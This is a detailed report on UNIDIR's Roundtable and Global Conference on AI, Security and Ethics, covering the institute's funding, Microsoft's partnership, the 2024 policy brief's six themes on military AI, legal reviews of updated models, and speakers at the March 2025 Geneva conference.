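# UNIDIR's meetings with technology companies on AI, security and ethics

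## What UNIDIR is and how military AI reached the United Nations

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, researches disarmament, arms control and international security. Since March 2024 it has brought technology companies, governments and researchers together to discuss artificial intelligence in security and defence, through a roundtable and a conference. The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which UNIDIR launched in partnership with Microsoft, is an invited group of experts. The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics (AISE) is a larger event in Geneva, open to all. Both deal mainly with military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to the choice of targets. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, known to diplomats as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), have been a small part of both, largely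 because states have divided disarmament work between different treaties and forums.

### The institute and its money

The president of France proposed UNIDIR to a special session of the General Assembly in 1978. According to the United Nations (1991), the institute opened in Geneva in 1980 as part of the UN's training institute, and the Assembly made it autonomous in 1982. The Assembly approved its statute in December 1984. Its autonomy means that a Director runs it under the guidance of a Board of Trustees. According to UNIDIR's *Backgrounder* (2020), the Secretary-General chooses the trustees for their knowledge, and they serve in a personal capacity, so they do not take instructions from their governments. The Director, Robin Geiss since April 2021, reports to the General Assembly every year. Under the statute, the institute is to gather information on disarmament in all fields, "particularly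 in the nuclear field", and to assist negotiations already under way.

UNIDIR publishes research, organizes meetings and advises states. In 2025 it released 132 publications and held 175 events with about 21,000 participants, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). It also trained 47 Geneva diplomats in the basics of disarmament, gave quarterly briefings to the UN's regional groups and spoke twice at Security Council meetings, once on AI.

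UNIDIR cannot negotiate disarmament agreements. Only states do that, and the General Assembly regards the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body that also meets in Geneva, as the "sole multilateral disarmament negotiating forum". If the participants in a UNIDIR meeting agree on a set of principles, no state or participating company has to follow them. The institute's influence depends on whether governments or companies decide to take up what it proposes.

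UNIDIR's other constraint is money. In the UN General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), member states repeated their concern that the institute relies "almost exclusively on voluntary contributions". Its revenue in 2025 was $12.7 million, down from $14.3 million the year before. The regular UN budget supplied $786,442 of this, about 6%, which pays for the Director, one other senior post, the quarterly briefings and three events a year in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nearly all the rest came from 44 donors, most of them governments. The European Union and Germany gave the most, about $2 million each. All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed, with amounts ranging from $20,000 from China to $388,085 from the United Kingdom.

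Microsoft is the only company in the 2025 accounts. It gave $250,000, almost exactly as much as the United States and Russia combined. Private money was part of the founders' plan. In a paper on the draft statute, the United Nations (1984) quoted an article under which contributions "from States and public and private organizations" would be the main source of finance. Donors usually say what their money is for, which may matter more for the choice of topics. In 2025 they tied 44% of it tightly to particular purposes and another 49% loosely to a research programme, leaving 7% for UNIDIR to spend as it saw fit. A subject that no donor wants to pay for is therefore likely to get little attention.

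### From autonomous weapons to military AI

Diplomats first took up AI in warfare through one narrow part of it, lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision once activated. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty through which states ban or restrict particular kinds of conventional arms. Its parties gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts, whose mandate is to develop elements of a possible future instrument on such weapons. By 2025 the debate there had lasted about ten years.

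This forum deals with weapons, so it does not easily cover other military AI, such as software that sorts intelligence, plans supplies or recommends targets to a human officer. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London and three other institutions complained in 2025 that these decision-support systems had no comparable forum. Some states also think the convention is the wrong place for a general discussion because not every country has joined it. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, has adopted its own resolutions on autonomous weapons each December since 2023, alongside the expert group's work.

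Discussion of military AI more broadly developed outside the UN. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) describes the summits as bringing together governments, industry, academics and civil society, and the General Assembly's process as more formal and more inclusive of states. The summits cover all kinds of military AI but have no UN mandate. Some governments have objected that such initiatives fragment the discussion and leave out the views of states that did not take part.

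On 24 December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to report back the following year. It also asked him to invite views from civil society, scientists and industry. The resolution, also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), encouraged UN bodies to convene exchanges on the topic with voluntary funding, which UNIDIR was already doing.

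The Assembly's resolution does not cover AI in the civilian domain. This excludes much of the problem for biological and chemical weapons, where a common fear is that a general-purpose AI model could help someone without much training make a pathogen or a toxin. Such a model is usually a civilian product.

The United Nations published the Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), on 5 June 2025. Its annexes contain replies from 31 states, the European Union and only one company, Microsoft. UNIDIR also replied, two weeks after its first global conference. It proposed a regular UN process on military AI, in which states would agree on core principles, which they could later develop into voluntary norms, and on confidence-building measures (voluntary steps, such as sharing information, that lower suspicion between states). The Secretary-General likewise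 recommended that states move towards "a dedicated and inclusive process".

The states agreed to something more modest. In resolution 80/58, of 1 December 2025, the General Assembly decided to hold three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva in 2026, open to all states and to international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. The Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write a factual summary for the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against. The exchanges ran from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), they were the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. UNIDIR opened its second global conference in Geneva on 18 June.

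### Why weapons of mass destruction are discussed elsewhere

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons each have their own treaty: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968), the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993). The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits all its parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament, whereas the two conventions ban biological and chemical weapons for every party.

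Verification, or checking that parties keep their promises, differs just as much. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor civilian nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate that visits chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and UNIDIR planned to start work in 2026 on a mechanism that might fill the gap.

Each treaty therefore has its own meetings, and often its own specialist diplomats. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold review conferences, including one scheduled for 2026, and preparatory committees meet in the years before each one. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have a working group on strengthening the convention. The obvious place for a government to raise concerns about AI and pathogens is a meeting under that convention, rather than a conference on military AI.

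The General Assembly also treats military AI and nuclear weapons separately. On the day it voted on resolution 80/58, on military AI, it adopted another resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which a state orders the use of its nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nuclear resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom voted against it but did not oppose resolution 80/58. A single resolution on both subjects would probably have received less support, which is a practical reason for leaving nuclear weapons out of a general text.

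Similarly, only four of the 66 paragraphs in the Secretary-General's report are directly about WMD. Several states told him they feared that AI could help in making biological weapons. In response, he urged governments to meet their obligations under existing disarmament and non-proliferation frameworks and to evaluate how AI affects those frameworks.

UNIDIR is organised along the same lines. Of its five research programmes, one covers WMD and another, Security and Technology, runs the AI conference. In 2025 the WMD programme did study what new technologies, especially AI, could mean for biological and chemical threats, and a separate project on the Middle East examined AI's impact there. But this work went mostly to people who follow the WMD treaties.

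### Why UNIDIR wanted companies in the room

Governments can negotiate about missiles or warheads largely among themselves because they own them, but companies do most of the research on AI and provide most of the investment. Defence ministries often buy or adapt what a company has built for other customers. The Secretary-General wrote in his 2025 report that innovation in AI "is largely driven by the private sector" and that much of the expertise is outside government. He was also concerned about how easily armed forces can repurpose civilian AI, an example of what arms controllers call dual use.

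UNIDIR (2026) later gave a further reason for starting its conference. Discussion of military AI had tended toward one of two extremes, either international law and global norms or technical design and corporate governance. Diplomats were having the first conversation and engineers the second, and UNIDIR wanted both groups at the same meeting.

Arms control has a partial precedent for involving companies in the chemical industry. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections of commercial plants. AI companies, by contrast, attend UNIDIR meetings voluntarily and do not have to give the institute access to their systems or report back on what they did afterwards. Many of the states that replied to the Secretary-General wanted industry to take part in future discussions, but the replies also included a firm reminder that states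 alone should make the decisions.

### The meetings

UNIDIR began with the Roundtable and added the conference a year later. It held no global conference in 2024; the series began in 2025. The main meetings up to December 2026 were these:

- March 2024, Bellagio, Italy: the first meeting of the Roundtable.
- September 2024, Seoul: a session on the Roundtable's priority themes, which UNIDIR and Microsoft hosted together during the second REAIM summit.
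- 27–28 March 2025, Geneva: the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters.
- 18–19 June 2026, Geneva: the second Global Conference, at the Palais des Nations and online.

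## The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics in 2024

The Roundtable first met in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center on Lake Como in Italy. Most participants came from industry and research, according to UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), a web summary of the policy brief that followed the meeting. UNIDIR also invited a few government representatives because the second REAIM summit was due in Seoul that September. The participants were to review how armed forces and security services were using AI, and to choose the subjects on which the Roundtable should develop guidance. They chose a shared knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, life cycle management and destabilization.

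UNIDIR's Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) explained that the institute limited the first meeting to military AI because governments were already working on it. In addition to the Seoul summit, there was the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in November 2023, which a growing number of states were endorsing. UNIDIR planned to extend the Roundtable gradually to national, environmental and human security. In its 2024 annual report, it described the Roundtable as the UN system's first multi-stakeholder platform on AI in defence and security, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part alongside governments. Outside the UN, the first REAIM summit had brought the same groups together a year earlier.

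### Seoul and New York

The Roundtable met again in Seoul from 4 to 6 September 2024, three days before the REAIM summit opened there. According to UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024), the institute chose the dates so that the two sets of discussions would support each other. Members were to review current approaches to AI in security and defence, apply the six themes to the settings in which armed forces develop and use AI, and agree on a workplan for the following months. The institute's web page on the Roundtable offers the Bellagio brief but no workplan, so outsiders cannot compare the members' plans with what they did.

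At the summit, UNIDIR and Microsoft held a joint session on the six themes. The session brought the themes to the attending governments, few of which had probably had anyone at Bellagio.

On 24 October the two partners took the Roundtable to UN headquarters in New York, with a 75-minute lunchtime event for diplomats attending the First Committee. UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024) lists the speakers as Afina and Persi Paoli, Michael Karimian of Microsoft, an AI specialist from Kenya's defence ministry, an official of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and a Dutch diplomat. Attendees needed an existing pass to the building and could not join online, so the audience must have been largely people who already followed UN business. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI on 24 December, but there is no evidence that the event affected the text.

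### Microsoft as partner

Microsoft was funding UNIDIR's work on technology before the Roundtable existed. In October 2023, *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) listed five governments and Microsoft as funders of the programme behind the study. In July 2024, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) listed nine governments as funders of UNIDIR's AI work, and Microsoft was still the only company.

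South Korea and Microsoft supported both the Roundtable and the brief. Such sponsors probably mattered a good deal, because UNIDIR could freely spend only 6% of its 2023 income, which it said was an all-time low.

Besides contributing money, Microsoft has staff among the Roundtable's members, co-hosted the summit session and spoke in New York. Karimian, a director of digital diplomacy at the company, argued for industry's involvement at a public Roundtable session in June 2025. According to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), he said that companies are well placed to notice risks early in development, and that UN principles on business and human rights oblige them to make sure that nobody uses their products for abuses.

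An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that Microsoft, which belongs to the industry that guidance on military AI would govern, helped convene the group that decided which guidance to work on. However, Afina and Persi Paoli wrote the brief themselves and state that it does not necessarily reflect the views of UNIDIR or its sponsors. Some of their proposals, such as audits after deployment, would also cost suppliers money. But they lean towards rewards over penalties, for example when they ask states to find "incentives to encourage companies and militaries" to comply. This may be simply because UNIDIR cannot punish anyone.

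### The six themes of the policy brief

Afina is a researcher in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme and Persi Paoli was its head. They published the brief in time for the Seoul summit. Its 30 recommendations range from studies that one researcher could write in a few months to one that leaves open the possibility of an international treaty.

The knowledge base comes first because, the paper argues, governments will never agree on universal definitions, and arguing about them can hold up everything else. The expert group on autonomous weapons had this trouble in its early years. The paper recommends a "living" lexicon, in which UNIDIR would record how different states and agencies define words such as "autonomy" and "control" and keep the entries up to date. A diplomat could then see that two governments mean different things by the same word, without either having to change its definition.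 UNIDIR had produced a lexicon for outer space security in 2023, which the chair of a UN working group had called "an invaluable tool". A similar catalogue would cover risks. It would add views from more regions and communities to UNIDIR's existing *AI Risks Taxonomy* (Puscas, 2023) and be revised continually.

Afina and Persi Paoli distinguish between trust among states, trust in the technology, and trust in the people who build, sell and command it. They recommend that participants identify "red lines", or uses of AI that nobody should attempt, including in future scenarios such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They also insist that red lines be based on evidence, to keep out exaggerated fears. These two demands are hard to reconcile. There is evidence about a targeting system that has already misfired, but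 there can be little about a system that does not exist yet, and a strict reading would delay any red line until someone had been harmed. Afina and Persi Paoli do not say what would count as enough evidence. Their recommendation that lawyers and engineers translate legal duties into technical requirements is probably more useful to a company, because an engineer cannot test software against a phrase like "feasible precautions" until someone has turned it into a measurement.

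The human element covers what diplomats have called "meaningful human control", "human oversight" and a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. No definition is generally accepted. Afina and Persi Paoli ask for a detailed study of where people influence a system, from screen design to operator training. They also ask buyers to budget for this, since training and testing can add a great deal to a system's price, and they admit that not every state can afford it. To reduce the cost, they propose a global network of scientists who would build testing tools and offer them cheaply to all.

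The brief's main concern about data practices is bias. It gives the example that carrying a gun means different things in different cultures. A model trained on data from places where few civilians are armed might therefore mark a herder with a rifle as a fighter, and an officer relying on it might attack someone the law protects. This problem particularly affects armed forces that buy software off the shelf, because the supplier trained it on data collected for other purposes. The brief recommends a study of military data practices, standards that outsiders can verify, and repeated legal reviews together with human rights assessments.

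Life cycle management covers every stage of a system's life, from design to disposal. Afina and Persi Paoli want guidelines for procurement, the process by which armed forces buy equipment, because a buyer has most influence over a supplier before signing a contract. The guidelines would set out what each side can expect from the other, including help after the sale. Afina and Persi Paoli also consider the end of a system's life neglected. An army that sells an old AI system may pass it to a buyer who doesn't know how it was used or why it behaves as it does, so they suggest agreed ways of identifying ageing systems and controlling their export.

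The last theme, destabilization, is the broadest and least developed. It covers arms races, cyberattacks, disinformation and the spread of AI to hostile groups, although Afina and Persi Paoli do not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They recommend norms for both states and companies, which might be a voluntary code or, if governments wanted one, a treaty. They also want safeguards on the transfer of military AI that still give poorer countries fair access to the technology. Open-source models make this hard because anyone can download them, which gives both small ministries and armed groups cheap access to AI.

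### An updated model under Article 36

The recommendation on repeated legal reviews has the most direct consequences for companies. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law. States designed this duty with hardware in mind, but software, unlike a shell, may behave differently years after lawyers approve it.

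Suppose a company sells an army a program that marks vehicles in drone video as military or civilian, for an officer who then chooses targets. The army's lawyers and engineers review the first version and approve it for daytime use in open country, provided the officer checks each result. A year later the company offers an update, trained on more footage, that finds military vehicles much more reliably.

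A hypothetical example shows why the army should review the system again after an update. In a test set of 900 military and 100 civilian vehicles, the old version labels 810 of the military and 98 of the civilian vehicles correctly, an overall accuracy of 90.8%. The new version labels 873 and 92 correctly, or 96.5%. Overall accuracy improves, but the number of civilian vehicles wrongly marked as military rises from 2 to 8. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish between civilian and military objects, so the old approval is not useful for judging the new version.

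For the army to repeat its review, the company would have to take steps that software firms often do not take for ordinary customers. It would have to announce the update in advance and switch off automatic installation, so that the army always knew which version its lawyers had approved, and explain what had changed in the training data and settings. It would also rerun the original tests to check that the update had not made the system worse at something it used to do well, a practice known as regression testing. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, describes this method. The army would then run its own tests, perhaps on secret footage that the company may not see, and the company would have to keep the old version working until the lawyers had finished.

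This would be difficult for both sides. At the June 2025 session, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubted that firms would open their algorithms to inspection, because they want to protect their intellectual property. That is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since the army can learn most of what it needs by testing how the program behaves, without seeing how it works inside. Delay is a harder problem, because an update may also close a security hole that an enemy could exploit while the lawyers deliberate. A sensible contract would probably let pure security fixes through quickly and hold back anything that changes how the program classifies vehicles.

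The legal basis for this is also weaker than the recommendation suggests. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and lawyers can disagree about whether an updated model is new, or whether software that only advises an officer is a means or method of warfare. Afina and Persi Paoli write that regular reviews "may be necessary", and rely partly on the general duty of states to respect the Geneva Conventions and ensure respect for them. Article 36 binds only states that have joined the protocol, which the United States has not. Companies have no obligation under it and are bound only by what the buyer puts in the contract, so the matter is best settled in the procurement guidelines that the brief recommends elsewhere.

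The technical explanation for repeated reviews is also a little misleading. It relies on the "ever-learning" nature of AI, especially of systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by pursuing rewards. But reinforcement learning is a training method, and most models stop learning when training ends. After that, they change when the company replaces them. An unchanged model can also become less reliable when its surroundings change, for example if the enemy starts to move troops in civilian lorries. Reviewing the program only after updates would miss this, so the army would also need to review it before using it in a new region or when facing new tactics.

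### Candour and accountability

UNIDIR decides whom to invite to the Roundtable, and some members have chosen not to appear on its public list. UNIDIR thanks them on its web page *RAISE* without saying how many there are or who employs them. It adds that taking part "does not confer, nor imply a specific position" on security and defence.

There are good reasons to keep the Roundtable's discussions private. A defence ministry official may describe a faulty system to colleagues but not in public, and an engineer may admit to a failed test if her company's customers will not read about it. Russian and Chinese researchers sit on the Roundtable with employees of Western companies, and some of them might find it awkward at home to have their remarks quoted. UNIDIR used a similar method with industry at the REAIM summit of February 2026, where companies discussed misuse and gaps in testing under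 the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it (UNIDIR, 2026). Outsiders cannot judge how much franker privacy has made the Roundtable's members, because UNIDIR does not publish minutes.

The loss of accountability is easier to see. The participants at Bellagio chose the themes, two UNIDIR staff members wrote the recommendations, and no company or government signed or is bound by them. A reader cannot find out whether a firm that sells targeting software argued for softer wording, or whether anyone objected to a theme. The brief lists points on which states and experts in general disagree, but not which participants took which side.

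The people with the most at stake are also the furthest from the discussion. At the June 2025 session, George Aden Maggett, a judge at Egypt's Supreme Court, raised the imbalance of power between technology companies in rich countries and the people their products affect in poorer ones, including civilians killed in current wars. The panel answered that governments, companies, civil society and individuals all share responsibility. This is a reasonable description of the many people who influence an AI system, but it would not help a victim's family decide whom to sue.

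UNIDIR could recover some accountability with little effort by publishing the countries and sectors of the unlisted members and, after each meeting, a short note of the main disagreements. It has instead added open events alongside the closed one. The 2025 global conference took up the same six themes (UNIDIR, 2026), and anyone could comment on them there, but the invited group had already chosen them.

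### What had become of the recommendations by late 2026

UNIDIR made the most progress on recommendations that it could carry out itself, through research or by holding meetings. Afina and Grand-Clément's October 2024 paper provided the recommended study of data practices within weeks of the Seoul summit. The call for sustained discussion among companies, researchers and states led to the two global conferences and to regional consultations that UNIDIR ran for the REAIM process.

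The record on interpreting the law is more mixed. Afina and Persi Paoli had asked for a manual of the possible readings of the law as it applies to military AI. UNIDIR consulted government experts in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore between November 2024 and March 2025, according to the publications listed in UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence*, and summarised the views of states and scholars in a background paper. In June 2026 it added a collection of scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, with questions for government lawyers to work through, as described in UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence and autonomy*. This work is useful, but it deals with autonomous weapons and largely leaves out software like the vehicle-recognition program above. It also grew out of a decade-old debate on autonomous weapons, so the Roundtable is only partly responsible for it.

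The lexicon had still not appeared by 17 June 2026, nearly two years after the brief, when Persi Paoli told an interviewer for UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) that the institute's new AI centre would produce one. In September UNIDIR's website still had a lexicon for outer space but none for AI, and no regularly updated catalogue of AI risks. Engineers and diplomats still gave different meanings to words like "trust", "predictability" and "human control", and the Office for Disarmament Affairs held a webinar on those differences in May 2026, as UNODA (2026) reported.

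Work on buying and retiring systems had begun. In February 2026 UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for industry that touches on procurement, though they were still looking for companies to help develop it. By June UNIDIR also listed decommissioning as a research topic. Some governments have moved in the same direction, though not necessarily because of the brief. A 2025 United Nations report noted that a growing number had adopted national strategies covering military AI from design to disposal. After the UN's informal exchanges that June, Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* offered states five questions to ask before signing a military AI contract.

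The recommendations that depended on states or companies accepting limits had made almost no public progress. The Roundtable had produced no agreed red lines, no international benchmarks for repeated legal reviews, no body to monitor compliance and no network of scientists with low-cost testing tools. Individual armies may well repeat their reviews when a supplier updates a model, but they rarely publish them. The first UN exchanges on military AI produced no agreed text, and Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) attributed future difficulties partly to the great powers' reluctance to make rules together. The brief had asked for start-up funds in 2024 and 2025 and lasting support after that, but in June 2025 He was still warning that platforms like the Roundtable had trouble finding funding.

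## The first global conference, March 2025

A year after the Bellagio meeting, UNIDIR took the Roundtable's subjects to a public audience. The first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics took place on 27 and 28 March 2025 in Room XXVI of the Palais des Nations. Anyone could register, and people who could not travel to Geneva could watch a livestream and send in questions. UNIDIR's event page, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025*, lists the speakers and links to a full recording, so outsiders can find out who argued what, which they cannot do for the Roundtable.

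UNIDIR's *A landmark forum for AI governance in security and defence* put attendance at nearly 500, with more than 50 experts contributing. In a press release three weeks before the event, UNIDIR (2025) had forecast the same attendance, including people online and in person. The total therefore probably includes online viewers, and far fewer people may have come to Geneva.

UNIDIR arranged the programme around the six themes from Bellagio. Life cycle management and capacity-building got the longest slots, nearly two and a half hours each, while trust got a single panel of six ambassadors. UNIDIR had planned an academic day followed by a policy day, but a Dutch defence official and a minister from the United Arab Emirates spoke on the first. Many of the shorter talks and the posters came from an open call for abstracts, which a five-member jury helped UNIDIR review. The jury included Michael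 Karimian of Microsoft, the conference's co-sponsor, who also spoke on a panel. The members judged in a personal capacity, and there is no sign that sponsorship secured anyone a place. Still, UNIDIR had asked companies for money in its *Call for Sponsorships* (2025), and Advai, a London firm that tests AI systems, supported the event and supplied two speakers.

The conference was deliberately held two weeks before 11 April, the deadline UNODA (2025) had set for views under resolution 79/239. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, opened it by reading a message from the Secretary-General, which UNIDIR (2025) published. He wrote that "the conversation has now come to the United Nations" and that the views of states would help to move it forward. Two weeks gives a ministry little time to redraft an official paper, so the conference probably did more to let governments air their existing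 positions than to change them.

The main written record is AISE Markers, a set of three reports by Afina and Mannsperger, who are colleagues at UNIDIR. They wrote the reports about a year after the event, and UNIDIR published them in 2026 ahead of its second conference. *Benchmark I* covers governance, *Benchmark II* covers technology, and *Benchmark III* covers practical uses. Afina and Mannsperger attribute most points to a named speaker in a footnote but paraphrase heavily, so it is sometimes hard to tell a speaker's argument from their own commentary.

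### Four governments and their approaches

Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry presented the AI strategy that the Netherlands adopted in 2023. It covers data science in general because other techniques may suit a task better than AI, particularly when data is scarce. One example is the Goalkeeper, which has defended Dutch warships against missiles for almost 25 years. It works largely on its own, but it runs on an optimization algorithm that the Dutch do not count as AI. This makes it a difficult case for diplomats, because a rule about autonomous weapons might well apply to it even though a rule about military AI could fail to cover it.

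According to van der Vlugt, about 80% of the work of making an AI system function is data governance, which means deciding who is responsible for data, how good it must be and who may use it. The ministry sets a central framework, and each command manages its own data. The ministry began with logistics and business operations, where records were already in good order, and left intelligence analysis, autonomous systems and military decisions for later. The hardest part was changing the habits of officers who relied on experience and seniority. The ministry ran simulations in which staff compared the decisions they made alone with those they made with AI's help.

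Before the strategy was in place, tens of thousands of Dutch military personnel had started using public chatbots, which were not designed for sensitive government information. The ministry therefore developed a version cut off from the internet. Van der Vlugt also worried about digital sovereignty, because a defence ministry has limited control over its own systems when private technology companies own most of the infrastructure.

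Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, argued that a state which simply buys technology and adds safeguards later does not learn the habits it needs to use the technology responsibly. The UAE prefers to develop technology jointly with its suppliers. When it worked with South Korea on its first remote-sensing satellites, each side shared its existing intellectual property, and together they created more. Sharaf also pointed to a space mission with the University of Colorado Boulder and to the UAE's nuclear programme, which had extensive arrangements for transparency and verification. The UAE works with partners from rival blocs at the same time, as long as this does not compromise its sovereignty, the credibility of its institutions or its partners' trust.

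This model suits satellites and reactors, where a project lasts for years and the partners get to know each other. It is less useful to a country that buys finished software. Jason Dass, from the attorney general's office of Trinidad and Tobago, said that small states mostly buy security technology and depend on choices that developers make abroad. Their courts must decide, for example, whether to admit evidence from a facial-recognition system that nobody in the country can examine.

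Sharaf was also concerned about armed groups. In *World must ensure AI weapons do not fall into wrong hands*, Stickings (2025) reported Sharaf's observation that some violent groups already own ballistic technology that some states lack. Sharaf said "almost everything today that we approach is turning into a dual-use technology" and called for controls as well as transparency.

Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry objected to much of the training that richer countries and institutions offer on military AI. In his view, it often covers only risks and sometimes leads to calls to ban certain capabilities. A government trained this way cannot judge for itself whether a system is worth having. Ng wanted training to cover opportunities too, and to be aimed more at policymakers, commanders and diplomats than at engineers. Singapore's own principles require military AI to be responsible, reliable,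 robust and safe.

Singapore has an interest in this argument because it wants to use military AI, but others without that interest made a similar one. Baudouin Ngah Akoh of the UN Development Programme said that African states needed the knowledge and infrastructure to shape the rules, as well as a seat in conversations led elsewhere. The weakness in Ng's case is that suppliers already advertise the opportunities, while independent advice on risks is harder to find, so a small ministry may reasonably want that advice first.

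China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the conference that trust was scarce and that export controls were one of the main reasons. Beijing sees controls on advanced technology as an attempt to contain its development, and it sees reported pressure on third countries to restrict their own sales as further proof. Shen warned that if the major powers build separate AI systems without shared rules, they will undermine the forums that depend on common ground, including the expert group on autonomous weapons. He also argued that gaps in development between countries become gaps in security. Maigné (2025) reported for UN News, in *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, that when asked to name one action that would build trust, Shen said governments should define the "line of national security" in export control.

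The usual defence of export controls is that any transfer of technology might strengthen the buyer's armed forces. Yuyin Liu of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association gave an example that lends this some support. In Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, the department was reportedly using a commercial image-recognition algorithm for military intelligence within a month of obtaining it. An exporter cannot easily tell which civilian sales will lead to military use. Joon Baek of Columbia University, speaking about lessons from nuclear arms control, added that chips are the easiest part of AI to track, partly because export controls already cover them. The measures that Shen blamed for destroying trust may therefore also be among the few ways to check compliance with an agreement.

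Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, had a more modest plan for building trust. He wanted states to share their methods for assessing risk and to test systems thoroughly under realistic conditions to find faults before deployment. States could do this without settling the dispute over technology exports. Afina and Mannsperger report no direct reply to Shen on exports, and no American official was on the panel.

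China's official submission to the Secretary-General was milder than Shen's remarks in Geneva. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) repeats the ambassador's call to regulate military AI in tiers according to risk, and urges major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It does not mention export controls, which were Shen's central complaint. It comes closest when it asks states to reduce proliferation risks without hindering peaceful uses.

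### What the company speakers argued

The second day opened with a 45-minute panel of "tech leaders" from Microsoft, Advai, the defence company Comand AI, Mozilla and a South African university. Karimian mainly argued that "reliability" needs a common definition and a threshold measurable before deployment. Without a common definition, a supplier may call a program reliable because it rarely crashes, while the army assumes that it rarely mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Karimian added that other industries also need such standards. He said that Microsoft limits police use of real-time facial recognition where it could cause harm, and that companies have a responsibility to share what they learn.

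"We see these systems fail all the time," said David Sully, Advai's chief executive, according to Maigné. He thought that principles such as fairness and robustness gave companies goals but not a way to reach them, and that nobody had yet worked out what robustness means for a given system. He said part of the problem was that many people learn to build AI but few learn to make it fail, so the organisations that buy it often cannot check a supplier's claims.

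His colleague Ben Fawcett divided the testing into three parts. For a program that recognises vehicles in drone video, reliability testing would check whether it is as accurate as the supplier promised. Robustness testing would try it in conditions missing from the training data, such as snow or a town in ruins. In security testing, someone would try to fool it. An enemy can benefit just by planting a few false alarms, which can make officers doubt every result and slow their decisions. Fawcett wanted developers to test throughout the design, as engineers do with a bridge, because a fault found just before delivery leaves almost no time to fix it.

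Advai sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. But researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), who had no such product to sell at the conference, reached much the same conclusion from their own failures. Their system forecast armed conflict accurately, yet its intended users did not trust it, and better performance figures made no difference. The researchers decided that the users were right, because the users could not see how the system worked or when it might go wrong. Alexa Timlick and Simon Polichinel von der Maase therefore proposed that such systems be auditable, controllable, transparent and secure.

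They supported the proposal with examples of accidents from outside the military. One financial firm installed a software update on only seven of its eight servers and had no automatic check that the job was complete, which led to catastrophe within 45 minutes of trading. A program that predicted public health needs worked well at first but later overestimated cases by 140%, and its users abandoned it. Continuous monitoring might have caught both problems early. The Oslo researchers wanted systems to "fail loudly", alerting the people in charge as soon as something unusual happens instead of carrying on.

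Paree Zarolia of Google described how the company manages safety while developing large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models predict likely next words and do not look up facts, so their output may be plausible but wrong. Google has people and other AI models try to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming. Its staff also write examples of good answers to sensitive questions, which requires them to decide what counts as a good answer.

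Zarolia also reported research on labelling AI-generated content. About one user in seven assumed that anything without a label was unmodified, so if only some companies label their output, unlabelled fakes look more genuine. Google can embed invisible watermarks that survive cropping and compression, but these help only if most of the industry adopts something similar. The talk is relevant to intelligence officers who have to judge whether a picture is real, but it was mainly about consumer products and provides little evidence about how Google would test a system for an army.

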